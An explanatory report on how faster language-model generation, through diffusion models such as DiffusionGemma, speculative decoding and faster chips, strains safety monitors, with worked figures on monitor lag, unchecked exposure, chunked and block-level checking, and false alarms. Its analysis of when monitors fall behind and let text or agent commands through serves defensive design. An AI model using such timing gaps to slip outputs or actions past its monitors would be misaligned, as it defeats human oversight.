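# Monitoring budgets for fast AI text generators

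## How text generation became faster, and what watches it

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, often check what those models write. Automatic systems called monitors do part of the checking, either while the model is writing or just after. They look for problems such as weapons instructions or a coding agent about to delete the wrong files, and people review some of what they flag. This work requires computing power, time and wages, and whoever set the budget probably assumed a model that writes about 100 tokens per second (a token is a word or a piece of one). By late 2026, several models write 1,000 or more. If a service switches to a faster model, can it keep its monitors as they are, and if not, which part of the budget has to grow?

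The answer depends partly on where the extra speed comes from, because some methods deliver text in a different form and some are fast only under light load.

### One token at a time

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. One run of the text through the network is called a forward pass. In the ordinary design, called autoregressive, each forward pass produces one new token. The serving software appends that token to the text and runs the network again. vLLM (2026), the project behind an open-source program for serving models, explains that generating four tokens therefore takes four passes, one after another.

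Most of the time in each pass is spent moving weights from the chip's memory to its processing units, and little is spent on arithmetic. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, one transfer of weights serves every user whose requests the server has grouped together, so generating a token for one user takes nearly as long as generating one for each of 256 users at once. A busy server uses its idle processors for other customers' requests, but when someone runs a model alone, that capacity is left over for the faster methods to use.

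### Writing a block at once

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released with open weights in June 2026, uses the spare capacity by working on 256 tokens of the same answer together. It belongs to the family of diffusion models, better known from image generation, where a network starts with visual noise and cleans it up over several passes. Google DeepMind made it by further training an ordinary model, Gemma 4, with about 25 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) sets out the procedure:

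1. The prompt goes through the network once, and the software stores the intermediate results so that later passes can consult them.
2. The software fills a canvas of 256 positions with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000. At this point the canvas is gibberish.
3. One forward pass over the whole canvas gives, for every position, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Each position can draw on all the others, so the end of a sentence can influence its beginning.
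4. The software ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread (it is near zero when almost all the probability sits on one token). It accepts tokens at the most certain positions until their entropies add up to about 0.1, and puts fresh random tokens everywhere else.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, each pass also receiving the previous pass's predictions, until the average entropy falls to 0.005 and two successive passes give the same most likely text. That takes about twelve passes on average, with a cap of 48.
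6. The finished canvas joins the stored context and a new random canvas begins, until the model produces a token that ends its turn.

Acceptance in step 4 is provisional. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026), a paper on overlapping successive blocks for more speed, notes that DiffusionGemma can revoke an accepted token on a later pass.

 In the terms of *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026), the text becomes final only when the software commits the whole block.

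An arithmetic problem in the technical report shows how DiffusionGemma revises its output. The prompt asked for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after. Gemma 4, which writes left to right, first answered −1, then reached −25 in its reasoning and had to append a correction. DiffusionGemma also had −1 in the answer's place early on, but changed it to −15 and then to −25, finishing in five passes. Its reader would have seen only −25. For a monitor, the important boundary is the end of the canvas, because text can change only until the canvas is finished.

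### How fast is fast?

A text generator's speed is the number of tokens it produces per pass divided by the time each pass takes. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, DiffusionGemma takes 13.56 milliseconds per pass over its 256-token canvas and produces 19.74 tokens on average, or 1,456 tokens per second. Gemma 4 produces 204 tokens per second on the same chip, or one every 4.9 milliseconds. DiffusionGemma is about seven times as fast because each pass takes nearly three times as long but produces almost twenty times as many tokens. It fills a canvas roughly every 0.18 seconds.

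The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives speeds from about 950 tokens per second on competitive programming problems to about 1,870 on school mathematics, because harder text needs more passes before it settles. Across seven benchmarks, DiffusionGemma also wrote less than Gemma 4, about 4,000 tokens per problem compared with about 7,200, so a monitor would have had little more than half as much text to read. The trade-off is lower quality, with DiffusionGemma scoring 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 82.3% for Gemma 4. In Google's launch post, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) recommend ordinary Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

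The main commercial line of diffusion models is Mercury, from the Californian company Inception. The newest model, Mercury 3, came out on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* gives its speed as 1,068 tokens per second on Nvidia chips, four to eight times that of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic built for speed. That puts those rivals at about 130 to 270 tokens per second. A jump from 100 to 1,000 tokens per second is therefore at the top of the range, and a service that already uses a fast model should expect a smaller one.

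Mercury's speed has changed little for some time. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reported 1,107 tokens per second for the previous version. The model, however, has grown to more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and become more capable, which widens the range of work people will give a fast generator. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, identifies agents and coding tools as the uses where speed matters most, since they call a model many times in a row.

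A model's advertised speed can differ a lot from its delivered speed. Microsoft Azure's page for *Mercury-2*, an older model, lists about 1,000 tokens per second, but the DiffusionGemma team measured about 600 through a public interface. Anyone sizing a monitor should therefore measure speed on their own traffic rather than rely on a figure from a launch post.

### Where the gain shrinks

All of DiffusionGemma's figures so far are for a chip handling a single request. In a busy cloud service, other customers' requests already use the idle capacity that diffusion relies on. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag say the speed-up is for local use and for few simultaneous users, with diminishing returns and possibly higher serving costs in heavy cloud serving.

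According to the technical report, ordinary Gemma 4 produces more total text than DiffusionGemma on one H100 beyond around 32 simultaneous requests. Google DeepMind had not yet tuned its software for more than one request at a time, so this crossover may well move up. vLLM's *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, a recipe for running the model, gives a throughput gain of about 1.9 times, and its sample command allows only four sequences at once.

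"Ten times faster" can refer to how quickly a model generates a single answer or to how much text a company's machines produce in a day. A company can multiply the speed of each answer while its daily output barely changes. Some monitoring costs depend on that speed and others on daily output.

### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding also uses idle processors, but it keeps the ordinary model and adds a small draft model. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them all in one forward pass, which is possible because checking existing tokens, unlike generating new ones, can happen in parallel. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) illustrates the method with a draft of five tokens. If the full model rejects the third, the software keeps the first two, discards the rest, and takes a replacement for the third from the full model's own probabilities, so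 one pass of the full model produces three tokens.

*Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper, breaks the gain into three quantities, from which it follows that

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\tau}{v + d}$$

where τ is the number of tokens gained per round, v the cost of the checking pass and d the time spent waiting for the draft, with v and d both in units of one ordinary pass. Take 4.4 tokens per round, a checking pass that costs no more than an ordinary one, and a wait of 0.4: the result is a little over 3. As more users share the chip v rises, so drafting meets the same difficulty as diffusion, though on a smaller scale.

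The effect of drafting on speed varies in practice. It took Gemma 4 from 204 to 303 tokens per second in Google DeepMind's tests. The figure in the title of Liquid AI's *Up to 3.2x Faster Inference with LFM2.5-DSpark* (2026) is a best case. vLLM found that the effect depended on the drafting method, the number of tokens proposed, the model and the workload.

Uno, from September 2026, combines drafting with diffusion. In *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze an ordinary model and trained a small set of extra weights, rather than a separate draft model, to draft a whole block in a single denoising pass. The original weights then check the draft. They report speeds up to 3 times those of the base model. For the largest group of requests that fits on the chip, they also report up to 3 times in the abstract, but up to 2 times in the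 list of contributions. Either way, some of the gain remains under load. Their main complaint against earlier diffusion models is about performance under load, because agents send many calls in parallel and timing one request on an empty chip describes a rather narrow case.

Uno's checking step provably preserves the base model's output distribution, meaning that every possible answer keeps exactly the probability it had before. A monitor tested on the slower base model's finished text should therefore make the same errors at the same rates on Uno's. DiffusionGemma offers no such guarantee. It is a different model from Gemma 4, with shorter answers and different mistakes, so its operator would have to measure the monitor's error rates again.

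### Faster chips

The last and oldest route is faster hardware. When the first Mercury appeared in February 2025, Inception's *Introducing Mercury, the first commercial-scale diffusion large language model* noted that such speeds had previously required specialised chips from companies like Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova. It also argued that the gains would compound, since a better algorithm runs even faster on a better chip. The chip in *Exstill* is designed to reduce the drafting time d by giving the draft model its own hardware.

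DiffusionGemma's speed depends heavily on the chip it runs on. At launch, Google reported over 700 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, a card for home computers, and over 1,000 on an H100. Early tests by the company Unsloth reached 2,000 on an RTX 6000. If an operator upgrades the generator's chips but not the monitor's, the generator becomes faster relative to the monitor, even though neither model has changed.

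### Kinds of monitor

The monitor in common use that needs the least compute is a probe. A probe is a very small classifier that takes the generator's internal activations (the numbers passing between its layers) as input instead of its text. The generator computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds little work, but it needs access to the model's internals and someone has to train it for each model.

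An external classifier is a separate model that reads the text and judges whether it is harmful. It can monitor any generator, including one whose weights are secret. Classifiers may get faster by the same means as generators. Inception sells Mercury Decide, a model for high-volume classification, alongside Mercury 3.

A reasoning model can also serve as a monitor. It works through the evidence in writing before giving a verdict, which takes longer but helps when the harm lies in a pattern across several steps. It often reads the generator's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked whether block diffusion makes this reasoning less useful to monitors, since much of the computation happens between revisions of the canvas. They adapted a set of tests that measure how much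 a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, and found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. They attribute this to details of how Google DeepMind built and trained the model, and warn that later models could be more opaque.

The last check is a person, who can weigh context and answer for the decision but reads no faster when the generator speeds up.

### Two ways of being wrong

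Every monitor misses some harmful cases and flags some harmless ones. Its recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. How useful its flags are also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in the traffic that are harmful, which improving the monitor cannot change.

Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, so 100 in all. A monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless answers. That makes 1,089 flags, of which about one in twelve is a real problem. In general, with base rate b, recall R and false positive rate F, the share of flags that are correct is

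$$\frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

If harm is ten times rarer, the same monitor catches 9 harmful answers among about 1,009 flags. More than 99% of its flags are now false, even though it is no worse at telling harmful text from harmless. Serious misuse is rare in most traffic, so a low false positive rate matters more than it might seem from the percentages.

### What monitoring costs

The most obvious cost of monitoring is computing, which includes chips, electricity and memory. A probe needs almost no computing, while a reasoning model that writes a page of analysis about each answer may need more than the generator did.

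Delay is the extra time a user or a program waits because of the check. People choose fast generators to avoid waiting, so they notice the delay. One of Inception's customers, which builds search for smart glasses, says an answer that takes five seconds "feels broken" on them. Some waiting has other causes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion*, an experimental model from 2025, wrote 1,479 tokens per second but had a fixed overhead of 0.84 seconds. That is about five times as long as it needed to write 256 tokens.

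Exposure is the text or actions released before the monitor's verdict arrives. An operator can avoid it by holding text back until the monitor has approved it, which engineers call buffered release, but this delays the output. The harm from exposure depends on what is released. A bad joke cut off after half a paragraph does little harm, but an agent can't undo sending an email or wiping a disk.

Each flag sent to a person also takes reviewers' time, whether or not it turns out to be real. Reviewing all 1,089 flags in the example at five minutes each would take about 91 hours, to find 90 harmful answers in a single day's traffic.

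## Whether a monitor can keep up with the text

Most services stream their answers, meaning that they send text to the user while the model is still writing. Whether a monitor keeps up with a streamed answer depends on its decision ratio: the time the monitor takes per verdict divided by the time the generator takes to produce the text judged. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, use this ratio to assess StreamGuard, a family of external classifiers that score an answer again after every new token. They write it as

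$$\rho = \frac{r}{\bar{g}}$$

where r is the monitor's average time per verdict and ḡ is the generator's average time per token. If ρ is below 1, the verdict on one token arrives before the next token does. If it is above 1, more tokens reach the user in the meantime, and the paper estimates their number as

$$L_{\text{extra}} = \max(0, \lceil \rho \rceil - 1)$$

where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up to a whole number. A ratio of 1.5 lets one more token out, and a ratio of 4 lets out three.

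StreamGuard recovers some time by predicting how harmful the answer is likely to become, so its score can rise at "To build a bomb, first you must", before any instruction has appeared. To train it, the researchers had four language models each continue every partial answer four times, then averaged an existing safety classifier's scores for the sixteen results.

The team timed its monitors on H100 chips, starting 1,024 tokens into a text and averaging over the next 1,024. A verdict took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the monitor's size. The two generators were versions of Meta's Llama 3. The one with 8 billion weights took 9.8 ms per token, and the one with 70 billion took 99.2 ms on two chips. Every monitor therefore reached a verdict in less time than either generator took to produce a token, although the largest monitor took 0.969 times as long as the smaller generator.

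Those generators write about 100 and 10 tokens per second. At 1,000 tokens per second a token takes 1 ms, so the ratio is simply the monitor's verdict time in milliseconds, and none of the monitors keeps up:

| StreamGuard version | Time per verdict | Ratio at 9.8 ms per token | Ratio at 1 ms per token | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.3 billion weights | 2.4 ms | 0.24 | 2.4 | 4.8% | 11.6% |
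| Llama 3, 1 billion | 3.2 ms | 0.33 | 3.2 | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 3.7 ms | 0.38 | 3.7 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 6.0 ms | 0.62 | 6.0 | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.5 ms | 0.97 | 9.5 | 4.9% | 4.5% |

The last two columns come from different test sets. Misses are counted on 813 harmful answers, and false alarms on harmless answers that are unusually hard to classify because their vocabulary resembles that of dangerous requests.

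A smaller monitor can better keep pace with a faster generator, up to a point with little loss of accuracy. The Gemma version with 1 billion weights is more than twice as fast as the largest monitor, misses fewer harmful answers and flags only slightly more harmless ones. The smallest version is faster still, but it flags more than twice as many harmless answers as the largest. Kavumba and colleagues used a plain research set-up and expect production systems to run both generator and monitor faster, but this would help only if the monitor sped up more than the generator. To keep up, the smallest monitor would have to become 2.4 times as fast while the generator's speed stayed the same.

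### The backlog

The formula assumes that the monitor is free to start on each token as soon as it appears, which holds when the ratio is below 1. For the slowest monitor and a generator at 1 ms per token, the ratio is 9.5. The formula gives nine extra tokens, or half a sentence, but this is too low if the monitor judges every token in turn, because it falls another 8.5 ms behind with each new token. When the generator finishes 1,000 tokens after one second, the monitor has 8.5 seconds of work left.

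If the harmful part begins at token 100, the monitor reaches it after 950 ms. By then the generator has written 950 tokens, so 850 more have gone out instead of nine. Even the fastest monitor in the table, at 2.4 ms, would let through 140. Harm at token n lets through roughly (ρ − 1)n further tokens, or the rest of the answer if that is shorter, so a long harmless opening increases exposure.

A monitor can avoid the backlog by judging several tokens at a time, as the full model does in speculative decoding. If a pass over ten tokens takes about as long as a pass over one, the monitor can cover all the tokens written since its previous pass. A harmful token is then judged once the pass under way and the next one have finished. With the slowest monitor this takes at most about 19 ms, however long the answer gets. The operator loses the separate verdict on each token, but this matters little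 when tokens are a millisecond apart.

Published speeds can hide the fact that a monitor is too slow for each user, because a monitor that serves many users has one speed per answer and another in total. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a monitor that scores every token, taking 22.2 ms per token for a single answer on an H100 and 23.7 ms when it handles 64 answers at once. Dividing 23.7 by 64 gives 0.37 ms per token, or 2,705 tokens per second overall, and the paper treats the figure for 64 answers as the one that matters in deployment. That figure is the right one for deciding how many chips to buy, but each of the 64 users still gets a verdict only every 23.7 ms, so the monitor falls behind if the generator writes more than about 42 tokens per second for each user. At 1,000 tokens per second, or 1 ms per token, the decision ratio is 23.7, but using 0.37 ms in the calculation would wrongly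 suggest that the monitor had time to spare. The monitor could be made faster, since most of its time on a single answer goes to starting operations on the chip and little to arithmetic.

Some monitors run inside the generator's own loop, so they can't fall behind, but they slow the generator down. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that a check at every token added about 2.3 ms, which raised its generator's time per token by 12%, from 18.8 to 21.1 ms. Adding the same 2.3 ms to a generator that needs 1 ms per token would cut its speed from 1,000 tokens per second to about 300. The real slowdown may well be smaller, because part of such overhead is bookkeeping. *PGuard* (2026), which describes another monitor of this kind, attributes the monitor's overhead partly to repeated small operations and to synchronisation between processors. Its remedy includes computing a score only every few tokens, at the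 positions where the application will use one.

### One check per chunk

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the text a chunk at a time. Their monitor, also called SentGuard, is a language model with about 4 billion weights. They call the chunks sentences, but its software cuts the answer at punctuation marks, including commas, and a chunk in their test averages only ten tokens.

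They compare three ways of scheduling the checks. Let N be the number of tokens in the answer, M the number of chunks, v the generator's speed in tokens per second, and D the time per check. Without a monitor, writing the answer takes N/v seconds.

- **Check once at the end.** The monitor reads the finished answer, and the total time is $N/v + D$.
- **Pause after each chunk.** The generator stops until the monitor has passed the chunk, so every check adds its full length and the total is $N/v + MD$.
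- **Check one chunk while the generator writes the next.** The software holds each chunk back until the monitor has passed it, but the generator keeps going. The total is

$$\frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\Delta + D, \qquad \Delta = \max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right)$$

Here (N/M)/v is the time needed to write one chunk, so Δ is the part of a check, if any, that doesn't overlap with writing. The last check runs after the writing is finished, so it always adds the full D.

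Yu and colleagues worked out the delays by replaying answers at simulated speeds of 20 to 320 tokens per second. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and the average check took 36 ms. The table gives their results for three of those speeds, with one small correction, and adds a row for 1,000 tokens per second, calculated with the same formulas.

| Generator speed (tokens per second) | Writing alone | Added by one check at the end | Added by pausing | Added by overlapping |
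|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms | 36 ms |
| 160 | 1,000 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms | 36 ms |
| 320 | 500 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms | 107 ms |
| 1,000 | 160 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms | 426 ms |

At 320 tokens per second, the paper reports 102.5 ms for overlapping, but the correct value from its printed formula is 107.25 ms. The reported number fits 14 stalls between chunks, but 16 chunks have 15 gaps, so this looks like a counting error. It makes no substantive difference.

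Checking one chunk while the model writes the next adds almost no delay as long as each chunk takes longer to write than to check. With ten-token chunks and 36 ms checks, this holds up to about 278 tokens per second. Several of the fast models on sale that don't use diffusion are already near or past that speed.

Beyond that point, the monitor limits the speed. The total time is then the time for the 16 checks plus the time to write the first chunk, which comes to 607 ms at 320 tokens per second and 586 ms at 1,000. Tripling the generator's speed therefore saves the user only 21 ms. StreamGuard also limits the speed if the service holds each token until the monitor has approved it. With the largest version, the text appears at about 105 tokens per second, however fast the generator is.

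For an answer this short, a single check at the end is the fastest safe option at 1,000 tokens per second. The user gets the whole answer after 196 ms, a third of the time the overlapped scheme needs. However, the first words also arrive after 196 ms instead of 46 ms, and with a 10,000-token answer the user would see nothing for ten seconds.

Longer chunks add little delay and still let the first text appear early. A check can finish while the next chunk is being written if each chunk has at least v × D tokens, which is 36 tokens at 1,000 tokens per second. If the software cuts the 160-token answer into four chunks of 40, each chunk takes 40 ms to write, which is longer than the 36 ms check. The added delay falls from 426 ms back to 36 ms, and the first text appears after 76 ms. A model that writes 256 tokens at once far exceeds the minimum chunk size. A service that already checks in chunks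 may therefore be able to keep its current monitor and increase the chunk size.

These numbers are somewhat optimistic. They come from average times for a single answer, with no other users' text waiting for the same monitor. They are also based on a fixed 36 ms per check, but a monitor that rereads the answer from the start would probably take longer as the answer grew. Cutting at punctuation also suits prose better than code, and coding is one of the main uses of fast generators. The software doesn't handle code, web addresses or decimal numbers differently from other text.

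### What a monitor catches from part of an answer

A fast verdict is useful only if it is usually right, and a monitor that reads the first twenty tokens has less evidence than one that reads the whole answer. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two chunks, with a false positive rate of 7.41%. Results varied between the sets. On Safe-RLHF it caught 98.3% within two chunks but flagged 15.2% of harmless answers, and on BeaverTails it caught 83.5% and flagged 7.9%. SentGuard can also return "uncertain", which these tests count as a flag, so an operator who let uncertain text through would get fewer false alarms but later detections.

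The false positive rate here is per answer. A harmless answer counts as flagged if the monitor objects to it at any check, so each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at every check, and the checks were independent, 16 checks would produce a false alarm on 7.7% of harmless answers. Successive checks of one answer are far from independent, so the rate will rise more slowly than that, but it will still rise with the number of checks. This is a second reason for an operator with a fast generator to use longer chunks.

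Monitors that do well on finished answers can do badly on partial ones. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, an external classifier built for complete answers, on their own test set, StreamSafe, which includes the generator's reasoning as well as its answer. On complete texts it scored 95.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. When it read the same texts chunk by chunk, it flagged 45% of the harmless ones. SentGuard had an advantage on StreamSafe because it was trained on similar data. On the four outside test sets, Qwen3Guard's false positive rate was much lower, between 5% and 20%. Still, anyone who moves a monitor from finished answers to partial ones should measure its errors again first.

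In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 answers a day, 100 of them harmful, SentGuard would catch about 90 of the harmful answers early. At a false positive rate of 7.41%, it would also flag some 7,400 harmless answers, so only about one flag in 80 would be correct. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than safety test sets do, which would lower the false positive rate. But the rate would have to be much lower before a service could cut off every flagged answer without annoying a lot of people.

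### Delay or exposure

When a monitor's verdict arrives after the text is ready, a service can hold the text until then or send it immediately. The large cloud companies offer both options. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the choice for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. In synchronous mode, the default, Bedrock holds one or more chunks of text and scans them before the user sees them. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background, and if it finds a problem, it blocks only the chunks that follow. This mode cannot mask sensitive information, such as phone numbers, because the text has already been sent.

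Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes nearly the same two options for the OpenAI models on Azure, again with buffered release as the default. With the asynchronous filter, the signal to stop arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or about 250 tokens at roughly four characters per token. A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces that much text in 2.5 seconds, and one that writes 1,000 produces it in 0.25 seconds. Because the limit is a length of text, the filter has to respond ten times sooner for the faster model.

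OpenAI's guardrail software also waits for all checks before showing text by default, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. OpenAI warns that the faster setting may briefly show violating content, and recommends it only for low-risk uses where speed matters. By default, NVIDIA's software instead sends the user each 200-token chunk before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, so users see at least 200 unchecked tokens however fast the monitor is. Operators who install such software without checking its settings unknowingly accept its default level of exposure.

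The default chunk size also affects how often a monitor must run. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), Bedrock's agents check the text every 50 characters by default. That is about 8 checks per second for a generator producing 100 tokens per second, and about 80 for one producing 1,000. A longer interval reduces the number of checks, and with synchronous filtering it doesn't show users any additional unchecked text.

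How much delay people will accept from a monitor depends partly on how long the answer takes to write. Microsoft says its guardrails add about 50 to 100 ms at each point where they intervene, so checking both the user's request and the answer adds 100 to 200 ms. This is hardly noticeable when the answer takes 1.6 seconds to write, but it can double the wait when the answer takes 0.16 seconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitor for commercial agent systems, allows each check a fixed fraction of the whole application's response time, which works out at under 100 ms in 90% of cases. The monitor meets this target, with a median of 19 to 25 ms and 90% of checks done within about 61 ms. If the application became ten times faster and the fraction stayed the same, the allowance would shrink to 10 ms, and even the median check would miss it. In practice the allowance would shrink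 less, because part of the response time is fixed overhead that a faster generator doesn't reduce.

The decision ratio uses averages, so the spread between the median and the slowest tenth also matters. A monitor can keep up on average and still let unchecked text through when a check runs long. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* warns that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error entry in the response. Developers who rely on the filter should therefore look for that entry, particularly after switching to a faster generator.

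Asynchronous filtering is easier to defend when the reader is a person, because nobody can read 250 tokens in a quarter of a second and Microsoft advises developers to remove flagged text from the screen once the signal arrives. A monitor with a ratio below 1 still doesn't eliminate exposure. StreamGuard raises an alarm only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. Its largest version caught 92.6% of harmful answers "on time", meaning by the end of the first harmful sentence, but most of that sentence may be on the screen by then.

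A program that receives the text can act on it immediately, so removing the text afterwards achieves nothing. For an agent, though, the operator can release the text without delay and hold back only the actions, such as sending an email or running a command. The wait before each action depends on how far behind the monitor is. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning in one second and ends with a command to delete files. The command has to wait 8.5 seconds if the largest StreamGuard monitor judges the tokens one by one, but about 36 ms if SentGuard checks them in chunks of 40 as they come.

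## What a monitor reads when text arrives in blocks

When a generator writes one token at a time, the operator chooses how much text to give the monitor at once. The operator has less choice with a diffusion model such as DiffusionGemma, which finishes 256 tokens together. Any of those tokens can change until the block is finished, so the natural unit to check is the whole block.

Judging text one block at a time makes the timing much easier. At 1,000 tokens per second, a 256-token block takes 256 ms to write. If a check takes 36 ms, SentGuard's average, the monitor can check each block while the generator writes the next, and then sit idle for 220 ms. The monitor's decision ratio is 0.14, compared with at least 2.4 for the StreamGuard monitors, which judge every token.

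A reply of 1,024 tokens arrives in four blocks. The four checks take 144 ms in total, but the first three run while the generator is still writing, so the reader has the complete reply after 1,060 ms instead of 1,024 ms. In chunks of ten tokens, the same reply needs about 102 checks. Run one after another, these take 3.7 seconds, so the reader waits that long for a reply the generator wrote in about one second.

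### Does a longer block take longer to check?

The comparison assumes that reading 256 tokens takes about as long as reading ten. Timings from DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, which are nearly the same network, suggest that this is close to true. A pass over 256 positions in DiffusionGemma takes less than three times as long as a pass for one new token in Gemma 4. The advantage of processing many tokens in one pass would be smaller on a busy chip.

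A monitor that runs at every token loses this advantage. The safeguard in *ADTGuard* added 2.3 ms per token whether the prompt had 128 tokens or 2,048, so the total delay depended on the number of checks and hardly at all on how much text preceded each one.

Timings for texts longer than a block give an upper limit on the time needed to check one block. *Opir* (2026), which describes a family of small safety classifiers, reports times for texts of 1,024 tokens, four times the length of a block. Its timings include a rival classifier with 0.3 billion weights, which Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues describe in *GLiGuard* (2026). These classifiers process the whole text in a single pass and score it directly, whereas many larger monitors generate their verdict as text. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compares the speed of a monitor that generates written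 reasoning with one that doesn't, using 500 user prompts on an H100.

| Monitor | Time per check | Ratio for a 256 ms block |
|---|---|---|
| Opir, fastest version | 9.3 ms | 0.04 |
| Opir, large version | 25.7 ms | 0.10 |
| GLiGuard | 29.0 ms | 0.11 |
| Dual-hypothesis comparison, no reasoning | 67 ms | 0.26 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion weights | 97.6 ms | 0.38 |
| Dual-hypothesis monitor, with reasoning | 664 ms | 2.6 |

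The set-ups differ, so the table is only a rough guide, but every monitor except the one that reasons finishes well within the time it takes to generate a block. That would still be true at DiffusionGemma's measured pace of a block every 0.18 seconds. A small monitor can also be nearly as accurate as a larger one. Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 of 87.7 on harmful prompts for their small monitor, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger monitors they tested.

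The instructions sent with each check also make checking time depend less on block length. In *Persona Guardrail*, a fixed preamble makes up about 93% of the monitor's input, so doubling the text to be judged would lengthen the input by only about 7%. This effect shrinks if the server stores its intermediate results for the preamble, because most of the remaining work is then processing the new text.

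For a monitor that pauses the generator during each check, *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) gives the slowdown as

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{T_{\text{check}}}{L \cdot T_{\text{token}}}$$

where L is the number of tokens between checks. That paper's classifier looks for useless repetition and not for harm, but the arithmetic is the same. It takes 4.95 ms and runs about every 32 tokens. On a model that needs 39 ms per token, the overhead is 0.4%. At 1 ms per token it would be 15%, and lengthening the interval to 256 tokens would bring it back to 1.9%.

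A monitor that reads text in blocks can still score each token separately. The monitor in *HaloGuard 2.0* gives each token a probability of being unsafe, based on the user's prompt and the reply up to that point. Since later text doesn't affect a score, one pass over a finished 256-token block should give essentially the same scores as 256 separate steps. The software can then find where the harm starts and release the text before it.

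### What larger units cost

If a generator writes one token at a time, checking its output in larger units delays the first text. A reader sees text after 46 ms if the monitor checks the first ten tokens, but after 292 ms if it checks a block of 256. A diffusion model takes 256 ms to produce that block even without a monitor, so buffered release adds only the 36 ms for the check.

If the operator releases blocks before checking them, the user sees about 190 words before the monitor starts. A verdict that arrives 36 ms later can stop only the next block. With the reasoning monitor in the table, two more blocks would appear before the verdict, so the user would see 768 tokens in total.

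A monitor that averages scores over a large unit can also miss a short piece of harmful text. The alarm rule in *HaloGuard 2.0* is designed to catch harmful replies of one to three tokens. It fires if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. *HaloGuard 2.0* warns that rules based on averages or long runs do well on benchmarks, where unsafe replies are mostly long, but miss very short ones. An operator who moves from ten-token chunks to blocks should therefore test the monitor on blocks in which only one sentence is harmful.

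### An instruction split across two blocks

Suppose someone asks how to get into a colleague's email. The first block of the reply describes how companies reset passwords and ends with the claim that the easiest way in is to pose as the colleague. The second block begins, "Call the help desk, say you have a new phone, and ask for a code." A monitor given only the second block would probably pass it, because it reads like ordinary advice for someone who has lost a phone.

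The remedy is to give the monitor the prompt and all earlier blocks with each new block. In the example, the monitor can then recognise the instruction before the second block goes out, although the first has already gone. For the 1,024-token reply, the monitor reads 256, 512, 768 and then 1,024 tokens of the answer, or 2,560 in all. Rereading from the start every ten tokens would mean reading more than 52,000 tokens.

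Larger blocks also make such splits rarer. A reply in four blocks has three internal boundaries, while one in ten-token chunks has about 101. At each boundary the monitor may have to judge an unfinished thought. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead into a refusal, a textbook summary or a usable procedure. A monitor that reads whole blocks more often sees which of these follows.

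A monitor that sees the prompt may learn to judge the prompt and ignore the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* tested for this with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The first version of the monitor got both right in only 13.9% of pairs. In its training data, 98% of unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so it could do well without reading further. The monitor was then trained again on 106,043 new replies. About half were safe, and in about half of the unsafe ones the harm started partway through. The final monitor uses the average of the two versions' weights. On six benchmarks, average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6 and false positives fell by 38%. Any monitor that receives earlier blocks as context needs the same kind of test, because it may flag a harmless second block based on what came before.

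### A block that contains a complete command

A command to delete a folder may take 20 or 30 tokens, so it can easily fit inside one block. When a model writes one token at a time, a monitor has a chance to flag the command before it is complete. When the model writes a block at a time, the whole command becomes final at once. If the agent's software runs commands as soon as they arrive, a background check that takes 36 ms finishes 36 ms after the command has started running.

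Holding back actions until the monitor approves them avoids this. A command may also begin in one block and end in the next. The software can't run half a command, so nothing is lost by waiting for the rest and judging it whole. For actions, then, the monitor should inspect the complete command and its context, wherever the block boundaries fall.

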